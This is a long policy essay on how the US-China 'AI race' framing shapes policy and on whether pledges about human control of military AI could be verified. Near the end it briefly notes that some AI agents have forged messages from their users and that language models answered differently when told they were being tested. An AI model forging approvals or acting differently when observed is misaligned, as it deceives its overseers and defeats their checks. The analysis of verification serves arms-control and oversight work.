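Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll that asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. A majority did. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The poll had no comparison group that answered without hearing about China, so mentioning China may have reduced support for regulation, though a majority still favoured it. A 2025 poll by the same company found that most voters also wanted to slow China's AI development.

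Public opinion is only indirect evidence, because a few hundred officials and executives make most of the important decisions on restraint. Nobody has run such an experiment on them.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a better guide to how governments behave. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower had photographs from spy planes and doubted that the gap existed, but he could say little about the photographs in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and won the 1960 presidential election.

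The Soviet Union had about four launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1961. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap. By September, satellite photographs had helped American officials cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Kennedy sped up the American missile programmes anyway, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

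Most of the building came after officials knew the missile gap was false, so belief in the gap can't fully explain it. The Air Force wanted the missiles, contractors had begun work, and a president who had promised to close the gap could not easily announce that it did not exist. The alarm probably made the programmes grow faster, and by the time the evidence changed, they had other supporters. The real gap favoured the United States, and many historians consider it one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

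Many Americans have a similar misconception about AI today. The best American models are probably six to nine months ahead of China's, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% of adults think China is more advanced in AI and only 12% think the United States is. A politician could campaign on an AI gap as Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap.

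Trump tells voters that the United States is "leading in AI by a lot" and must keep racing. This view is harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap, which photographs could disprove by showing that the Soviet Union was behind. Trump already believes that China is behind and does not treat that as a reason to slow down.

### What followed the warning of 2018

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an AI race, or even just talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

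The language of a US-China AI race has spread, as predicted. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how it grew from an occasional talking point into an established position in American debates over competition law, data privacy and industrial policy. In July 2025 the White House called its national AI plan *Winning the Race*. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that this language is now changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship, and is deepening their mistrust.

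It is harder to say whether arms-race language made anyone less careful. American companies have strong reasons to hurry regardless of China, since their closest competitors are one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to human-level AI is mostly between companies based in the United States. If OpenAI shortens a safety test because Anthropic is about to release a model, competition with China may be only the public excuse. Governments also did more about AI safety after 2018 than before, including agreeing in Lima that humans should control nuclear weapons. They might have done even more without the arms-race language, but there is no way to test this.

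### Decisions of 2026 that cited the rival

One test of whether fear of China caused a decision is what officials said in private, where they had less reason to say things for effect. Another is whether the same fear led to different policies at other times, which would suggest that something else determined them. It also helps to separate the rivalry, which is real, from the description of it as a race.

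**The Pentagon's push for military AI.** In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI acceleration strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI. On 30 September, five days after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The rivalry probably helped cause both decisions, because the Pentagon has to plan for a war over Taiwan against a much larger enemy than Iran. But every army had already learned from the war in Ukraine that it needed drones, so the United States would be buying them even if nobody spoke of a race. The arms-race framing is more likely to have affected how much risk officials accept. Treating delay as the greater risk makes sense if losing the race would be a disaster, but much less sense if a malfunctioning weapon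 could start a war with China.

**Reluctance to regulate.** Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as an example of how American politicians use the race to oppose regulation at home, and argues that the race also reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Much of this looks like justification for positions held for other reasons. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable AI rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", a concern that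 would lead him to resist strict rules even if China had no AI industry.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article, calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" to justify an unpopular AI programme. It shows that companies and officials have a motive to exaggerate, and quotes an investor who told opponents of his planned data centre in Utah that stopping construction would let China take over American democracy. But people with a motive to exaggerate a threat can still believe in it. According to an Axios column quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, senior Biden officials were blunter about China in private than in public, and said that they calculated every move on AI to keep China from winning. This is good evidence that fear of China was a real cause of American policy. Yet the same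 administration required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and negotiated the Lima statement with Xi, so the fear did not by itself determine its policy on regulation.

China's leaders have been no more willing to slow down than Trump has. Victor Gao cited the rivalry as the reason, saying that China will never allow another country to dominate AI. But the framing seems to matter less here than the fact that China is behind. A freeze in late 2026 would have preserved an American lead of several months and a 16-fold advantage in computing power, and any government in second place would object to that. American talk of dominance makes the objection easier to defend, because Chinese officials can present a proposed slowdown as a way of keeping China behind. They might well accept a slowdown more readily if China were level or ahead, though the Americans would then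 like it less.

**Chip controls during talks.** The rule on overseas computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rivalry plainly caused the rule, since there would have been nothing to restrict without a Chinese AI industry. The race language explains less, because American officials have used it to defend opposite policies. Those who restrict chips say that this keeps China behind. When the administration let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, supporters said that the sales would help the United States win by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

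In these decisions, the rivalry usually appears to be a real cause, while the arms-race language is mostly a way to win an argument. The language can still affect the result if an official needs to mention China to get a budget or defeat a bill, even if the official has another motive. It probably matters more for restraint than for spending, because restraint has fewer organised supporters.

### When rivalry leads to restraint

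Fear of the other country has also produced restrictions. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that American officials began using export controls to decide which American models the public could have, partly because they suspected that people in China would use those models to attack American infrastructure. China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, out of a similar fear. These measures limit who can use a model but do little to slow its development. Even so, they show that talk of a race does not always lead to less regulation.

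Bessent said the same leaders also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military decisions. When CNBC asked how this fitted with trying to win, he called the two matters "very different" and said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right in game-theory terms. A country that let AI start a military operation without a human would gain a little speed but share the danger of a mistaken war, so it has little to gain from breaking the rule alone. It probably has much more to gain from having the best model, so two governments can be in a stag hunt over human involvement and a prisoner's dilemma over model development.

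The understanding is encouraging, but it required little of either government. Neither had announced any plan to let machines start wars, and neither has given up a weapon. The understanding shows that leaders who talk of winning can still agree to rules that require them to give up little, but not that they would accept a more demanding rule, such as a limit on training larger models, where the benefits to each side depend on the other complying.

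Calling AI an arms race can even support an argument for limits. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. He concludes that the world needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. Ferguson presents the rivalry as at least as serious as Trump does, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he emphasises the danger both countries share.

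People who want restraint may do better to emphasize the "arms" in "arms race" than to deny that there is a race. The United States won the race to the Moon, and the Soviet Union lost little except prestige. Nobody won the nuclear arms race in that sense, and in 1972, after years of building up their arsenals, the two governments signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. The 2018 survey offers slight evidence for this approach, since the one message that clearly reduced support for military AI was the warning that competition could start a world war.

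## Whether restraint on military AI could be verified

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile silos and submarines, which each government could count in satellite photographs. Software is much harder to count. Suppose Washington and Beijing put in writing the pledge that Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans will be involved in major military decisions, and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The inspectors could count the drones, but they would struggle to find out who or what decides when a drone attacks.

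### What an inspector would see

An American inspector who opened up a Chinese attack drone could learn little from its hardware about whether it needs an operator's approval to strike. The inspector might find a camera, a radio, a small computer and a warhead. A single software setting could determine whether the computer waits for approval after marking a target or attacks without it. A drone that needs no approval may still use a radio to send pictures home, and one that does need approval may still use a computer to steer and recognise targets.

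An inspector could ask to read the software and record its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole program. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character, so a matching hash on the next visit would show that the same program was installed. But the owner could have run a different program between visits, and in a war could switch a whole fleet to new software within hours. A ban on updates would close this gap, but no army would accept one after watching both sides in Ukraine rewrite their drones' software to get around jamming.

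The decision to attack may be made by software outside the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software directing many drones at once can select targets and decide when to strike, so American rules should treat it as a weapon too. Its main example is Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map. Delta now also keeps drones out of each other's way, analyses live video and carries messages. If a network like this were more autonomous, an inspector could take apart every drone without finding the program that chose the targets.

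### What counts as human control

Even with full access, the two sides would argue about what to look for, because human involvement can take different forms. An operator might approve each strike, or a commander might approve either a whole mission or attacks on any warship in a certain area for the next six hours.

American policy permits the looser end of this range. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the requirement for "human judgment over the use of force" means that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without a human in the loop. Allied wording is no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and neither phrase specifies how many strikes one decision may cover.

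The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." It does not ban such weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive allows waivers and leaves key terms ambiguous.

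These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon had published no new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is still the one to compare with China's position. However, its force is now less certain, because Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment.

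China set out its position in a 2022 paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. It calls an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it has these features:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of the conditions or the target;
- it learns by itself and develops beyond what humans expected.

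Most readers take this to mean that a weapon must have all five. On that reading, the two texts would treat some invented weapons as follows:

| Weapon | US directive | China's paper |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that attacks a ship an officer has selected | Semi-autonomous, so usually no special review | Acceptable |
| A drone boat that picks its own targets but that people ashore can recall | Autonomous, allowed after review | Acceptable, because people can stop it |
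| A drone that hunts for radars in a fixed area and cannot be recalled | Autonomous, possibly allowed after review | Probably not unacceptable, because it attacks only radars |
| A drone that attacks anything, keeps learning and cannot be stopped | Fails the directive's requirements | Unacceptable |

Few generals would want a weapon that meets China's definition of unacceptable, because it might turn on their own troops. China could therefore sign a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. The American text defines its category much more broadly but permits most of the weapons in it. A treaty based on either text would be easy to comply with and hardly worth verifying. A treaty that required a human to approve every target would restrict both armies, but neither text requires this.

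American practice is also changing. The Pentagon approved new targeting principles in April 2026 but did not publish them. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, they refer to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing current systems, but a Chinese official would have good reason to ask when the Pentagon will start using AI that initiates actions.

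Some of the people building military AI systems could not answer all of an inspector's questions about them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps teach staff the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

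### Why inspection can make a state less safe

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation of such difficulties in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to monitoring, which has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information can help the other side attack. If catching cheating requires more information than a state can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even when both states would prefer one.

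Mobile missile launchers are a simple example of the problem. Inspectors need to find the launchers to count them, but the same information would let an enemy bomb them. The fear of spying is also well founded, since American agencies used the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

This trade-off is severe for military AI. To show that its drones always wait for approval, the PLA would have to reveal how they recognise ships and what they do when they lose their radio link. The United States could use this information to design decoys or jam the link at the worst moment. The trade-off is even more severe for nuclear forces. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments could probably tell each other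 which steps they reserve for people, but neither would let the other inspect the wiring of its command network.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe took the argument further in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of why states limit some technologies and not others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine things closely to catch a violation. If the technology is widely embedded, close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. States are least likely to reach an agreement when both are true.

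The limits that the naval powers set on battleships in 1922 were relatively easy to verify, because battleships were easy to tell from civilian ships and took years to build. Limits on biological weapons are much harder to verify, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for years, using a network of supposedly civilian institutes as cover.

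Most military AI is closer to biology, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A program that spots ships in satellite pictures can serve an insurer or a missile unit, and armed forces use similar software for repairs, supplies and medical records. Very large training runs are more like battleships, because they need enormous buildings and a great deal of power. But these buildings also do other work, so an inspector looking for a forbidden training run might walk past computers that serve banks, hospitals and the army.

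### Counting chips and watching data centres

The most developed verification proposals deal with these large runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of checks, so that anyone who defeated one would still have to get past the others. The layers include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

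An agreement would probably begin with each country declaring its advanced chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit some of the sites to check serial numbers. They would also need to know how the chips had been used. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The owner would later have to account for each fingerprint with records of a permitted training run.

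Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If China declared a million chips and used 1% of them in a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in that run. The sample would cover only declared chips, so to find a hidden data centre inspectors would also need sales records, factory output figures and signs of unexplained power use. Chips made in China would be harder for outsiders to trace than imported ones.

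Devices could monitor traffic on the cables between chips. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. A limit on traffic between groups could therefore block most large runs without shutting down ordinary services. The distinction is becoming less clear because models now do much of their learning by practising on problems, and a data centre producing millions of practice answers looks a lot like one serving customers.

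Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal verification tools were not yet feasible. They were still hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access to a data centre can often do without them. The difficulty then becomes political rather than technical, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

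Even perfect monitoring of data centres would reveal little about who controls a weapon. A program that recognises warships can be trained on a few chips in an office, and an army could download a published model and adapt it without a large training run of its own. Such monitoring is much better suited to verifying a limit on superintelligence projects than a pledge about drones.

### Checking who made a decision

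Tamper-evident logs come closer to verifying the pledge itself. Each entry would record what the machine proposed, what the operator saw, and when the operator approved or refused. It would also contain a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry would break the chain. Every evening, each country could send the other the hash of its latest entry, which would reveal nothing about the contents. If an incident happened a month later, the country that kept the log could hand over the relevant entries, and the other could check that nobody had changed them since.

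The timestamps would also show if an officer had approved targets every three seconds. But an army could falsify the log from the start by recording approvals that no human had given, much as some AI agents have forged messages from their users. It could also leave a secret unit's weapons out of the system.

The United States may soon require logs of this kind for domestic reasons. The Senate draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would require autonomous weapons to record their target-selection data and logic, and would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed a different version in July, that the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November, and that both expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a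 final text. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind these provisions, is in line to chair the Senate committee that would draft a new version if both expire.

A simpler method would be a demonstration, in which Chinese officers watched an American drone find a target on a test range and wait for permission to fire. This would show that the drone can wait, but not that it always does. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Language models have also given more peaceful answers when researchers told them they were being tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that AI-powered weapons can be unreliable in unfamiliar environments. A drone that behaved well over the Nevada desert could therefore behave differently over the Taiwan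 Strait, even if nobody had cheated.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's consent, and they can learn a lot from weapons in use. If a drone loses its radio link and still finds and attacks a moving target, nobody is approving that strike. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart captured Russian V2U drones, which CSIS calls fully autonomous. The United States and China are not fighting each other, so each has few of the other's weapons to examine. A weapon's behaviour is also ambiguous, because some missiles have for decades guided themselves over the last stretch to a target that a person chose.

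Whistleblowers could reveal things that sensors cannot detect, such as an order to ignore the approval step. They are much more likely to come forward in the United States than in China. Chinese officials could read about the Pentagon's unpublished targeting principles in the press within about two months, whereas a PLA officer who told a journalist about a similar document would risk prison or worse. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore constrain the United States more than China, and American officials would be aware of this.

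| Method | What it could check | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Where declared chips are | Hidden sites and small military models | Possible soon if governments allow visits, though records are incomplete |
| Data-centre monitoring | Large training runs | How armed forces use a finished model | Physical inspection is possible now; secure monitoring devices need years of work |
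| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone rewrote a record, and how long approvals took | False entries and unlogged weapons | The mathematics is old; no two rival armies use it this way |
| Demonstrations | Whether a weapon can wait for a human | What it does after the visitors leave | Ready |
| Intelligence | Deployments, exercises and behaviour in combat | Settings inside the software | In use already, with uneven results |
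| Whistleblowers | Secret orders and false records | Programmes whose staff stay silent | Partly ready in the United States, hardly at all in China |

### How much detection is enough

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation if detection is likely enough that a state expects to do better by complying. Suppose, using invented numbers like those in the race game, that a state scores 3 if both sides keep an agreement, 4 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if it cheats and the other side finds out in time to respond. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than 3 when *p* is above one third. At a 25% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.25, so the state does better by cheating, but at 40% it is worth 2.8, so the state does better by complying.

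A one-in-three chance of detecting cheating is a modest target. Three methods that each had a 15% chance would together have a 39% chance if they were independent, but a government that has planned its deception well may evade all three at once.

The requirement that detection be timely is harder to meet. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret project that takes two years, they have a 36% chance of finding it before it finishes, which is just enough to deter cheating. If AI tools cut the work to one year, the chance falls to 20% and cheating becomes worthwhile. Faster AI research therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce even if inspection gets no worse.

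False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose an honest state has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused, after which the agreement collapses and leaves it with a payoff of 1. The expected payoff from complying falls from 3 to 2.8, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 33% to 40%. With software, the chance of a false accusation may be higher than 10%, because an innocent update can look like a violation.

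### What race thinking does to inspection

The required chance of detection depends heavily on what a cheat expects to gain. If only the prize changes, the numbers are these:

| Value of undetected cheating | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 21 | 90% |

Trump's claim that the race has no second place, and Bessent's that nothing else would matter if China won, both belong near the bottom of this table. A government that believed them would expect its rival to cheat unless inspectors were almost certain to catch it. For a combined 90% chance of detecting cheating, three independent methods would each need a 54% chance of success instead of 15%. An inspection system that is adequate for officials who expect a lead of a few months could therefore be inadequate for those who expect permanent dominance.

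Rivalry also gives each side stronger reasons to keep inspectors out. A full inventory of China's chips would show the US Commerce Department which shortages hurt most, and so which exports to restrict next. American companies would fear losing their methods to Chinese inspectors, and Anthropic would not even let METR publish most of the evidence on how the company had sped up its research. The sabotage strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same flaw. It calls for some inspection of data centres to keep the peace, but the inspectors' governments would also be planning how to disable those data centres.

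Hostile governments have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived near one in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray canisters leaving the plant, because a missile the treaty allowed looked much like one it banned. The X-rays let inspectors tell the two apart without seeing the whole design. No equivalent exists yet for AI. A device that could confirm a single fact about a program while hiding the rest would do more for an agreement on military AI than further work on definitions.

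### Steps that need no inspector

Some promises are worth making without verification because a government would gain nothing by secretly breaking them. The Lima pledge is mostly of this kind, since neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf, whatever the other does. But a leader who feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation might want to make it partly automatic. The Soviet Union built a system for that purpose in the 1980s, though it kept a human crew in the system. The pledge is therefore safest while both governments are confident that their commanders would survive a first strike.

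Each side also has its own interest in reporting a runaway drone, keeping uncrewed craft at a safe distance and labelling AI-generated intelligence, so none of these measures requires inspections.

Some cooperation on civilian AI might require little trust. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that the United States has an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software, and can do so without trusting China or slowing down. Zhang and Du acknowledge that reporting a failure can expose a weakness to attackers. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a joint declaration that the latest research on controlling AI models should be public. A government could sign the declaration and still withhold its best research,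 but it would have little to gain if its rival's models were harder to control.
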